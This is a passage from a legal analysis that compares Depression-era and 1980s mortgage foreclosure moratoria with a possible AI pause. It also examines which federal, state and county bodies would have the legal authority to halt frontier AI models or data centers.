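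The next two reasons concerned fairness to lenders. Relief had to suit the emergency, and the state could grant it only on reasonable conditions. Hughes thought Minnesota's conditions were reasonable because the borrower still owed the whole debt, interest kept running, and the lender received rent while it waited. Most lenders were banks, insurance companies and mortgage companies, which wanted a safe return on their money, not a home. Some lenders were in a different position, but the legislature could write the law for the typical case. Hughes also accepted the automatic 30-day extension because it was meant to give borrowers time to apply to a court.

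Finally, the act was temporary. It had an end date, a judge could shorten any extension, and the act could not validly outlast the emergency.

Hughes didn't make clear whether a moratorium had to satisfy all five tests. Feinberg (1934), in *The New York Mortgage Moratorium Statute*, asked whether they were requirements or only factors to weigh. The answer mattered a great deal to states whose laws met only some of the tests.

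Justice George Sutherland wrote for the four dissenters. He argued that the framers had adopted the Contracts Clause to stop exactly this kind of law, after state legislatures had repeatedly relieved debtors in the hard years after the Revolution. The Supreme Court had struck down extensions of 12 and 18 months in earlier depressions, and Sutherland saw nothing new about this one that could justify a different result.

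He also thought the rent was poor compensation. Without the extension, the lender would have owned the house and could have kept the rent or sold the property, so the rent gave it only part of what should already have been its own. The objection has some force, because the rent reduced the lender's loss but didn't make up for it. But the majority required only reasonable protection, and later courts adopted that standard.

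### Iowa: a stay unless the lender shows good cause

Iowa acted two months before Minnesota and was more generous to borrowers. Benton reports that one Iowa farmer in seven had lost land to foreclosure between 1926 and 1931. Under a February 1933 law, a borrower facing a foreclosure suit could apply to have it postponed until March 1, 1935, and the court had to agree unless the lender showed good cause to refuse. A companion law in March extended redemption periods on the same terms.

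The good-cause standard in these laws therefore worked as a presumption in favor of the stay. The Iowa Supreme Court (1935) explained that borrowers were entitled to the stay once they asked for it, and that the lender had the burden of proving good cause against it. In a case that reached the Iowa Supreme Court (1934), the trial judge granted an extension after finding that the lender hadn't met that burden.

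The statutes didn't define good cause, but the courts looked at what the delay was for. The Iowa Supreme Court (1937) repeated that the law was meant to give owners time to refinance or pay their debts and save their farms, not to allow "mere delay" or help owners profit from speculation. On that reasoning, a lender could defeat an application by showing that the borrower was acting in bad faith or had no realistic chance of keeping the farm.

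The main test of Iowa's redemption law was *Des Moines Joint Stock Land Bank v. Nordholm*, which reached the Iowa Supreme Court in 1934. David and Elsie Nordholm had borrowed $12,000 against their farm and missed a $390 payment in August 1931. The bank demanded the whole loan, won a judgment, and bought the farm at auction for $11,000. A judge extended the redemption period by almost 22 months and let the Nordholms stay. Their rent was half of their corn and two-fifths of their small grain, which suited a farm better than a fixed cash rent because they owed less when the harvest was bad. If they broke the court's terms, the judge could cancel the extension.

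The Iowa court upheld the law three months after *Blaisdell*. According to Benton, it asked whether the law had a legitimate aim and used reasonable means under both the federal and the state constitution. Courts thus accepted both Minnesota's approach, which required borrowers to persuade a judge to grant a delay of up to two years, and Iowa's, which required lenders to persuade a judge to refuse one.

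### The laws that failed

Oklahoma's act of March 1933 combined a blanket stay with relief for good cause. Section 1 gave every defendant in a foreclosure suit nine months to answer, instead of the usual 20 days. Borrowers did not have to apply for the extra time or pay anything for it. Sections 2 and 3 let judges postpone individual cases on terms such as payment of interest and taxes, or a reasonable rent.

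When a lender in Tulsa asked for an ordinary 20-day summons, the court clerk refused to issue it. The lender sued the clerk, and in October 1933 the Oklahoma Supreme Court struck down section 1 and upheld the rest of the act in *State ex rel. Roth v. Waterfield*. In a companion case, the court held that a separate rule in the state constitution barred the legislature from changing the procedure in suits already under way.

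After the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Blaisdell*, the clerk's lawyers argued that the whole Oklahoma act was valid under that decision, but the state court disagreed. Davis (1989), in *Constitutional Law*, reports that the court saw two differences from Minnesota's act: section 1 granted a fixed delay instead of leaving the decision to a judge, and it gave the lender no compensation. Justice Swindall, dissenting in *State Ex Rel. Roth v. Waterfield*, saw no material difference between the two acts. Because section 1 was both blanket and unconditional, the case doesn't show whether either defect alone would have made it invalid.

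The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against two Arkansas laws, but not simply because they gave blanket relief. The first protected life insurance money from creditors, and in *W. B. Worthen Co. v. Thomas* (1934) the Court held that the state couldn't apply it to an existing debt. Feinberg quotes Hughes's explanation that the relief was "neither temporary nor conditional". Sutherland agreed with the result but said this law was not really different from the one in *Blaisdell*.

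The second case, *W. B. Worthen Co. v. Kavanaugh* (1935), concerned bonds that had paid for local street improvements. If landowners didn't pay their share, the bondholders could have the land sold. Arkansas cut the penalty for late payment from 20 percent to 3 percent and stretched the foreclosure process from about two months to years. The Court, including the justices who had voted to uphold Minnesota's moratorium, unanimously struck down the changes because they were so one-sided that landowners had little reason to pay.

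Texas lost for a different reason, under its own constitution. Its moratorium let judges stop a sale in an individual case and attach conditions. In *Lingo Lumber Co. v. Hayes*, for example, a judge blocked a sale until May 1, 1934 at the latest and required a $300 bond. But in *Travelers Insurance Co. v. Marshall* (1934), the Texas Supreme Court held that the state's moratorium legislation violated the Texas constitution, whose bill of rights, like the federal Constitution, protects contracts and places its guarantees beyond the general powers of government. The court did not have to follow *Blaisdell* when interpreting its own constitution. A state that plans an AI moratorium should therefore check its own constitution as well as the federal one.

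### New York's blanket law and the importance of payment

New York's law of August 1933 was much closer to a blanket stay than Minnesota's or Iowa's. It suspended foreclosures against borrowers who had failed to repay principal, without requiring them to apply to a court or prove hardship. But it didn't protect borrowers who fell behind on interest or taxes, so most lenders continued to receive some income.

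If a property had earned more in the previous six months than it cost to run, the lender could also ask a court to order the borrower to put the surplus toward overdue principal. The judge could allow foreclosure if the borrower didn't pay. Farms and owner-occupied homes were exempt.

Feinberg doubted that the New York law would survive, because it didn't leave the delay to a judge's discretion and had no provision for rent. He wrote that much of the law couldn't stand if Hughes's tests in *Blaisdell* were strict requirements.

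New York's moratorium lasted more than a decade. In *East New York Savings Bank v. Hahn* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a one-year extension that the legislature had passed in 1943. Davis points out that borrowers had to keep paying taxes, insurance and interest, and quotes the Court's praise for the legislature's "frequent reconsideration" of the law. The legislature had studied the effects of each extension and adjusted the law as conditions changed.

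Two laws from the farm crisis of the 1980s help show which feature mattered more. Kansas let farmers stop the enforcement of judgments against their land, stay on it without paying rent or taxes, and buy it back at its market value. A court determined that value at a hearing, and it was usually far below the debt. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the law in 1987. In 1986, Oklahoma banned one group of lenders, the Federal Land Bank of Wichita and its local associations, from starting any foreclosure in the state's courts for a year. The Oklahoma Supreme Court followed *Roth* and held this ban unconstitutional too in *Federal Land Bank of Wichita v. Story* (1988).

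| Law | How a borrower got the delay | What the lender received meanwhile | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 1933 | Automatically for up to 30 days, then by applying to a judge | Rental value set by the judge | Valid (1934) |
| Iowa, 1933 | By applying, unless the lender showed good cause | Rent or income set by the judge | Valid (1934) |
| Oklahoma, 1933, section 1 | Automatically | Nothing | Invalid (1933) |
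| Oklahoma, 1933, sections 2 and 3 | By a judge's decision | Interest, rent or taxes, depending on the terms | Valid (1933) |
| New York, 1933 onward | Automatically, if only principal was overdue | Interest; sometimes surplus income | Valid (1945) |
| Kansas, 1980s | Through a court process | No rent | Invalid (1987) |
| Oklahoma, 1986 | Automatically | Nothing | Invalid (1988) |

Whether borrowers had to keep paying explains these results better than whether courts had discretion over relief. New York's automatic stay survived because borrowers kept paying interest, while Kansas's law failed even though a court held a hearing. The cases are few, and Kansas's law was also flawed in reducing the debt itself. But they suggest that a relief clause is neither necessary nor sufficient for a moratorium to survive in court.

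Discretion still helped because it let a judge match the rent to the property and shorten the delay if a borrower's finances recovered. The Oklahoma court mentioned the lack of discretion as one of section 1's two faults. Discretion is most valuable when the legislature can't set a fair condition for everyone in advance. New York's legislature could set one because every mortgage already stated its rate of interest.

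Oklahoma's 1986 ban also shows how a short blanket law can fail to help anyone. Jim and Margie Story asked for its protection while it was in force, but the trial judge refused because he thought it was unconstitutional, and the ban expired before the justices ruled. The state argued that the bank could sell its loans to a corporation that Congress had set up, which could then foreclose. One dissenting justice found that reasonable, but the majority answered that making a lender give up its contract rights was no substitute for letting it enforce them.

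### When the emergency ended

Iowa's moratorium ended with its emergency, as the *Chastleton* rent case allows. The legislature renewed it in 1935, finding that the original emergency continued, and again in 1937, citing new troubles that included a severe drought and destructive insects. The second extension was due to expire in March 1939. In *First Trust Joint Stock Land Bank v. Arp* (1939), the Iowa Supreme Court held that the facts no longer supported a finding of emergency and struck down the 1937 law.

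Benton notes that the court in *Arp* didn't discuss whether the law treated lenders reasonably. Without an emergency, the state had no justification for interfering with the contracts, however fair the law's terms were. The lender's right to show good cause made the Iowa law easier to defend in 1934, but the court still struck the law down in 1939.

Minnesota extended its moratorium until July 1942. By the early 1940s, most other states had let their laws lapse or had lost them in court, according to Benton. New York's lasted longer partly because the legislature kept producing new reasons for it. The Supreme Court had been skeptical of predictions in *Chastleton*, but in *Hahn* it praised New York for acting on "responsible forecasts". New York's forecasts were more persuasive because the legislature revisited them often.

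A moratorium may not need an end date. Feinberg argued that the date was legally unnecessary because a court would end the law once the emergency was over, and New York's highest court took a similar view in 1934. But Hughes counted the limited term in favor of Minnesota's law and the lack of one against Arkansas's. A drafter loses little by including a date, and requiring annual renewal also gives the legislature a regular reason to update its findings.

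Iowa took a different approach after *Arp*. In April 1939 it passed a permanent law that let a borrower ask for a postponement only if drought, flood, hail, pests or similar causes had led to the default, or if the governor had declared an emergency because of a depression. The legislature removed the presumption in favor of a stay, so the borrower had to show that one was justified, and a judge could refuse. A borrower could normally get only one postponement, and a receiver collected the rent for the lender.

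That law was still in force 45 years later, when Benton wrote that no court had yet ruled on its constitutionality. It has lasted much longer than any of the general stays, but it gives borrowers much less. *Court Rules that Farm Couple Lacked Good Faith When Seeking Delay*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes a more recent case. The couple applied at the last minute and had little evidence that rain had caused their default. The court refused the delay because they had no prospect of redeeming all the land.

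### The farm crisis of the 1980s

Minnesota revived its moratorium in May 1983, when unemployment was high and farm prices were low. The new act again combined blanket provisions with relief by petition. It doubled the notice lenders had to give before foreclosing on a home, from 30 to 60 days. A borrower could also ask a judge to postpone a sale for up to six months, or 12 months for a farm home on more than ten acres. Filing the petition stopped the foreclosure at once, and the court had to hold a hearing within 30 days.

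The act gave borrowers less extra time than it seemed to, because any delay they obtained before the foreclosure sale shortened the redemption period after it by the same amount, although at least 30 days of that period had to remain. Amundson and Rotman calculate that the net gain was only 30 days. The extra time before the sale was still more useful, because a borrower could then save the property by paying the overdue installments rather than having to buy it back.

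Relief by petition also reaches only people who know they can ask for it. In 1984 the legislature extended the act for a year and required lenders to tell borrowers in default that relief was available. Foreclosures had continued to rise in at least one part of the state, St. Louis County, which recorded 52 in 1980 and 173 in 1983.

Amundson and Rotman describe testimony from 1984 in which lenders' representatives warned that the moratorium would reduce future lending. One said that two-thirds of Minnesota's mortgage money came from outside the state and that federal lenders might withdraw it. He recalled that a federal mortgage buyer had already penalized Minnesota over another law, at a cost of nearly $300 million. Another representative said that banks were finding it harder to sell Minnesota mortgages to investors, which left them with less money for new loans.

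This evidence has obvious weaknesses. The witnesses represented the industry that the moratorium restricted, and the $300 million figure concerned a different law, which set the terms on which a lender could demand early repayment when a house was sold. Lawless made a broader case, based on how farm lenders reacted to the relief laws of the 1980s. He concluded that the laws had no lasting benefit and made it harder for farmers to borrow later, including financially sound farmers who had never needed a delay. He wanted states to help reduce and restructure farm debts instead of blocking foreclosures.

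### How far the mortgage cases apply to AI

The biggest difference between a mortgage moratorium and an AI moratorium is who needs relief. In a mortgage moratorium, the pause itself was the relief, because it protected the borrower and burdened the lender. An AI moratorium protects the public and burdens the developer, who is therefore in the lender's position. A relief clause would release a developer from the pause.

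Minnesota's procedure is therefore a poor model for an AI relief clause, because the party that wanted the pause had to apply to the court. Iowa's is closer, because once the borrower applied, the court would normally grant the stay unless the lender showed good cause against it. A statute could likewise stop all covered deployments and let a developer show good cause for an exception. *Nordholm* gives some support for placing that burden on the party that wants to be exempt from the pause, though it arose under the Contracts Clause and didn't involve speech.

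The lender in *Nordholm* also received rent, whereas nobody would pay a developer during an AI moratorium. Read strictly, *Roth* and *Story* would then be unfavorable precedents for a blanket pause. But they concerned laws that left a mortgage contract lawful and stopped the lender from enforcing it, while an AI moratorium would make the activity itself unlawful for a time. Even Sutherland accepted that a state could do this. He wrote that if a state banned the manufacture of whiskey, the ban would end a contract to make and deliver whiskey without violating the Contracts Clause. The clause also restricts only the states, so it wouldn't apply to a moratorium passed by Congress, and modern courts no longer require an emergency before a state can interfere with contracts.

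An AI moratorium also differs in how many parties it affects. Minnesota had a huge number of similar mortgages, so it made sense for Hughes to let the legislature deal with the typical case. Only a few companies train frontier models. If one makes a medical model and another a coding agent, the typical case is harder to identify, and a blanket pause will look harsher to the company it fits worst. This is a practical reason to include a relief clause, though the mortgage cases don't require one.

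But judges would find good cause much harder to assess for AI, because they would have little experience to draw on in deciding whether a new model was safe enough to release. Courts had postponed foreclosures and supervised sales long before the Depression, and Hughes pointed to that history when he upheld Minnesota's act. A local judge could also find out what a boarding house would rent for.

The warning about later lending is also less relevant to an AI moratorium. Lawless objected that foreclosure relief hurt the farmers it was supposed to help. If an AI moratorium made investors reluctant to fund frontier models, some of its supporters would consider that a success.

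The 1930s emergency was also much easier to prove. Judges could see the price of corn and the number of foreclosures, and Iowa's judges could see when conditions had improved. A legislature that pauses AI to prevent a disaster would have to rely mainly on forecasts. For that kind of moratorium, New York's repeated studies and short extensions are a better model than a single declaration of emergency.

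## Finding the legal authority for a pause

In 1933, Minnesota's governor and legislature each issued a moratorium on foreclosures, but only the legislature's survived in court. A drafter therefore first has to find a body with the power to order a pause. Five kinds of body might try to pause AI, and challengers would attack the authority of each in a different way.

| Body | Where its power comes from | How a challenger would deny it |
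|---|---|---|
| Congress | The power to regulate interstate commerce | The statute gives an official too much unguided discretion |
| Federal agency | An act of Congress | The act doesn't clearly authorize a pause |
| President | An act of Congress or the Constitution | The act concerns foreign dealings or military supply, and not domestic AI |
| Governor | The state's constitution and statutes | The order makes policy that belongs to the legislature |
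| County | Powers that the state has given it | The state never gave it this power, or it skipped a required step |

### What Congress can do and what it can delegate

Companies sell frontier models nationwide, so a federal ban on deployment falls well within Congress's power over interstate commerce. A ban on training is only slightly harder to defend. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban growing cannabis at home for personal use, because all such growing combined could affect the national market. The same reasoning would cover a laboratory that trains a model only for internal use.

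Two rulings that limit Congress's commerce power would not help a developer much in challenging a moratorium. In 2012 the Supreme Court said Congress couldn't use the power to make people buy health insurance, whereas a moratorium requires companies to stop doing something they already do. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas held that the power didn't extend to pausing evictions, because he did not regard eviction as economic activity. Selling access to a model plainly is.

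The better argument against a federal statute is that Congress delegated too much of its power. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let officials fill in the details of a law only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for breaking this rule only in 1935. In one of those cases, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits but gave him no guidance on when to do so. A bill providing only that "the President may prohibit the deployment of frontier models" would have the same defect.

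The advocacy group Consumers' Research tried to revive the rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress never set a rate or a cap, and the group argued that the commission was in effect levying a tax of its own design. The Court upheld the program six to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found enough guidance in the statute, which requires payments to be "sufficient" for the program and describes which services to support and for whom.

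Kagan added that Congress must give more guidance when an official's decision affects the whole economy than when it settles a narrow technical matter. This standard would bear on the secretary's annual threshold adjustments under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The safest course is to state the threshold's purpose in the statute, such as covering every model that could give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Three justices would have struck down even the telephone fund, so a drafter should give more guidance than the minimum required.

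### How the federal eviction moratorium ended

*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) is the clearest warning to a federal agency that wants to order a moratorium.

Congress began the federal eviction moratorium in March 2020, when it barred evictions for 120 days from homes with federally backed mortgages or certain federal aid. That ban lapsed in July. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a much broader one, which protected tenants anywhere in the country who declared that they couldn't pay the rent and had nowhere suitable to go. Landlords who ignored it risked fines and jail. Congress extended the CDC's order by one month, and the agency then extended it repeatedly, until the end of July 2021.

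The CDC relied on a 1944 public health statute. The first sentence of the relevant provision lets officials make regulations they judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The second gives examples, such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures". The agency reasoned that evicted tenants would crowd into shelters or other people's homes, that some would cross state lines, and that the virus would spread.

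Realtors' associations and landlords from Alabama and Georgia sued. A federal judge in Washington ruled for them in May 2021 but put her ruling on hold during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court left the hold in place by five to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the moratorium was unlawful, but he voted to keep the hold because the moratorium had only a few weeks left and he wanted to give governments time to distribute rental aid. He wrote that any further extension would need new legislation.

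Congress passed no law extending the eviction moratorium, but on August 3, 2021, the CDC issued a new order limited to counties where the virus was spreading fast. On August 26, the Supreme Court voted six to three to lift the hold on a lower court's ruling against the moratorium, which ended it.

In an unsigned opinion, the majority began with the text and used the examples in the second sentence to interpret the first. Fumigation and the destruction of infected animals act on the disease directly, whereas stopping an eviction affects it only through a chain of later events.

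The majority wrote that even if the text had been ambiguous, Congress must speak clearly before an agency uses a power of "vast economic and political significance". The new order still covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. As a rough measure of the economic stakes, the majority cited the nearly $50 billion in rental aid that Congress had provided. The majority also saw no obvious limit to the CDC's reading, which might let the agency order free grocery deliveries for the sick or free internet service so that people could work from home. In more than 75 years, no official had used the statute for anything comparable.

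Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the same statute allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. He also objected to deciding such an important question without full briefing and argument.

The CDC had limited its last order to certain counties and to tenants who qualified for protection, but those limits didn't save it. A relief clause wouldn't have saved it either, because the agency lacked the power to impose the underlying rule.

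### Major questions after the tariff ruling

The Supreme Court named this approach the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity supply from coal toward cleaner sources. In an extraordinary case, an agency needs more than a merely plausible reading of a statute. The justices treat a case as extraordinary if the stakes are very large, the agency has found a new power in an old law, and Congress has considered granting that power and declined.

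An agency that used an old product-safety law to halt frontier AI would face all of these objections. Challengers could also cite the bills now before Congress as evidence that Congress hasn't yet granted the power to do this.

Dissenting in *West Virginia*, Kagan argued that Congress uses broad language on purpose, so that agencies can deal with problems nobody foresaw, and that the doctrine lets judges ignore that language. Advanced AI is a good example of such a problem. But her view lost, and since 2024 judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

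The President is subject to similar limits. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor any statute had given him that power. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Court ruled six to three against President Trump's tariffs on imports from most countries. He had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" importation during a declared emergency, and the Court held that this word didn't include the power to impose tariffs.

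*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is only partly right to treat the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority, including Kagan, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs.

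A president who paused AI at home would therefore be in a weaker position than one who restricted it abroad. Six justices have applied the doctrine to domestic rules, and some of them would relax it only for foreign policy or national security.

### Emergency and defense powers

The tariff ruling left most of IEEPA intact. A president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad may still prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That power suits a ban on selling model access to a foreign army but not a general pause, because an American company that serves American customers involves no obvious foreign interest. The government might argue that the company's foreign shareholders have such an interest, but IEEPA would then cover nearly every large company in the country.

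IEEPA also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a serious obstacle to using the statute against AI models. In 2020, a federal judge relied on this limit to block an IEEPA order that would have removed TikTok from American app stores. Four years later, Congress passed a law against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

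The Defense Production Act of 1950 has broader wording. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, as Rozenshtein recounts, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. A president could try the same with AI chips. If he assigned most of the country's large computing clusters to defense work, companies couldn't use them to train new commercial models.

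But a pause would use the act to stop production, when its purpose is to get things made and delivered to the military. The act also limits the president's power to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. He must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Officials have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have had little occasion to interpret it. Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so anyone relying on it now would also have to show that Congress had renewed it.

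The act does at least let a president collect information from companies. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, to make AI companies report on training runs and safety tests. Reports like these wouldn't stop any company from developing AI, but they could help Congress decide where to set a threshold.

### Export controls and the Anthropic order

Of these powers, only export law has taken frontier models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from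 American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Commerce had regularly sent such "is informed" letters to chip exporters, usually about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the tool familiar but its breadth here unprecedented.

As authority, the letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern. But a rule about military intelligence services in a few countries is an odd basis for a license requirement that covers every foreigner.

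A harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company exports technology if it releases the technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States. But a user who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

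Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. *Harvard Law Review* finds this argument unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes that version.

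*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might qualify. This argument would support a rule against dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones.

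No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a future challenger would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and could not attack the agency's reasons as inadequate.

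Even if the order was lawful, it's a poor model for a domestic pause. It stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could have cut off only the foreign ones.

### What Executive Order 14409 does about licensing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to take the opposite approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

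Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause only prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for a license, so it is narrower than The Standard's description of the order as ruling out mandatory licensing. The clause doesn't restrict powers that come from a statute, such as export control, and it can't bind Congress or the states. The president can also revoke it at any time. Anthropic couldn't have sued to enforce it, because the order expressly creates no rights against the government.

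*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the voluntary program became compulsory in practice. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a general release in early July. It's hard to know how much the action against Anthropic influenced OpenAI, but any developer would have noticed it.

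An informal pause like this is quick, and a developer that has agreed to wait has little to challenge in court. But it's also easy to break. If OpenAI had refused, the government would have had to rely on the same doubtful reading of export law for the legal power to stop the release.

### New York: a governor withholds permits

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. It directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to hold back discretionary permits for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another state agency completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

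According to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, the order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It also doesn't affect local permits or any application the department had already declared complete. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, but Hochul hadn't signed it, and her staff described an order as the fastest way to act.

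The order relies on the governor's power to direct a department that answers to her, since she generally can't forbid people to build. If the law already requires a developer to get the department's permission, and the department has discretion over whether to give it, she can tell the department to wait. The word "discretionary" matters because officials must issue some permits to anyone who meets fixed conditions, and an order to withhold those would contradict the statute. The exemption for complete applications also helps avoid a conflict with state law, which sets deadlines for deciding them.

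If a data center developer sues, its best precedent is probably *Rapp v. Carey* (1978). A New York governor had ordered many state employees to disclose their finances and give up certain outside activities. The state's highest court held that he had gone beyond carrying out the legislature's policy and made his own. The developer could argue that Hochul did the same when she chose a threshold and exemptions different from those in the legislature's bill. She could reply that state law already requires environmental review, and that she only changed the order in which officials do the work.

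The governor's legal position would weaken the longer the pause lasted. Her office described it as lasting up to a year, but the text contains no such limit (Mondaq, 2026). A one-year delay to finish a study looks like administering the permit law, but if the study took four years, a court might well conclude that she had suspended the law.

A governor who wanted to pause AI models couldn't easily copy this method. Data centers need state permits for things such as air pollution from backup generators, but developers generally don't need a state permit to train or release a model. A governor would have no permit to withhold until a legislature required one.

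### Hill County: a blanket pause without authority

Counties have the weakest claim to authority of the five, and Hill County, Texas, is an example. On May 12, 2026, its commissioners voted three to two to stop new data centers, power plants and large battery projects outside city limits for up to a year. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the county attorney told the commissioners at the hearing that they could revise the text however they wanted, but that he didn't believe they had the authority to enact a moratorium.

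RCM Hill, a developer, sued 15 days later and demanded $100 million. It planned to build a 1,235-megawatt data center on more than 800 acres that it had contracted to buy for over $80 million. That was about $100,000 an acre, while the county's appraisers valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre. Before committing itself, the company had obtained a letter from the county's chief official, Judge Shane Brassell, confirming that the county had no zoning and required no building permit.

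Even a short pause could have ruined the project. To keep its place in a one-time review by the state's grid operator, RCM Hill had to certify by July 10 that it had every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. It argued that it could certify neither during the moratorium, and that missing the deadline would delay the project by a year or more.

RCM Hill's complaint included claims for lost property, but its main argument was that no law allowed a Texas county to halt development. Texas cities can zone land, but counties can do only what the state's constitution or statutes allow, expressly or by necessary implication.

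On June 4 the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium and adopted a checklist for data center developers. Brassell told Goldenstein (2026) that the checklist drew on several state statutes and had a firmer legal basis. He still called the pause a success, because some of the less desirable projects had left the county. RCM Hill later withdrew its suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward RCM Hill's legal fees, according to the local television station KXXV.

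Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether the moratorium was lawful. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the quick repeal supports RCM Hill's view of county power, but the county's authority for the new process is also doubtful. In nearby Hood County, developers sued for approval of two data center projects, claiming that the county had already approved their concept plan automatically. A state judge dismissed that suit in July, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). Because he ruled on jurisdictional grounds, the dismissal is weak evidence that Texas counties may review such projects, but Hood County kept its review process.

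### Logan County and the steps a county must follow

Logan County, Illinois, had more power than Hill County because Illinois counties can zone land. In May 2026 the Logan County board approved a 12-month moratorium while Hut 8 was seeking permission for a $5 billion data center. But *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the state's attorney, the county's own lawyer, found the moratorium invalid because the board had skipped the zoning board and the public hearings that should have come first.

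No court was involved, although Hut 8 had threatened to sue. The county then prepared to consider the company's applications in August, but by July 31 it had shelved them because the state's attorney found technical mistakes, which Hut 8 disputed. Illinois Times reported that the company could correct the mistakes and return in September at the earliest. So the ordinary review process delayed the project even after the moratorium had collapsed.

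Some states expressly authorize local governments to impose moratoria, which removes the problem Hill County faced. Minnesota lets a city pause a land use for up to a year while it studies new rules. A data center owner has nevertheless sued the city of Eagan over its one-year pause, alleging that the city lacked authority, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). The owner will probably have to show that Eagan didn't meet the statute's conditions.

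North Carolina also authorizes local moratoria, but a local government must explain what problem it faces, why other responses would be inadequate, and what it will do during the pause and by when. *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a developer has sued Chatham County for violating the state's law on moratoria. A legislature that wants to let an agency pause AI could copy North Carolina's approach, but should expect developers to check whether the agency has met each requirement.

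## Building a factual record that survives review

A body with clear authority to pause AI may still have to show that it had good reasons. How much evidence it needs depends on who orders the pause and on what the court thinks the pause restricts.

### Three standards of proof

Congress usually needs the least evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television companies challenged a law that required them to get a local franchise if their cables linked separately owned apartment buildings, but not if the buildings had the same owner. The Supreme Court upheld the law under rational basis review, writing that a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If a court applied this test to a statute that paused frontier training, Congress wouldn't need to have held any hearings.

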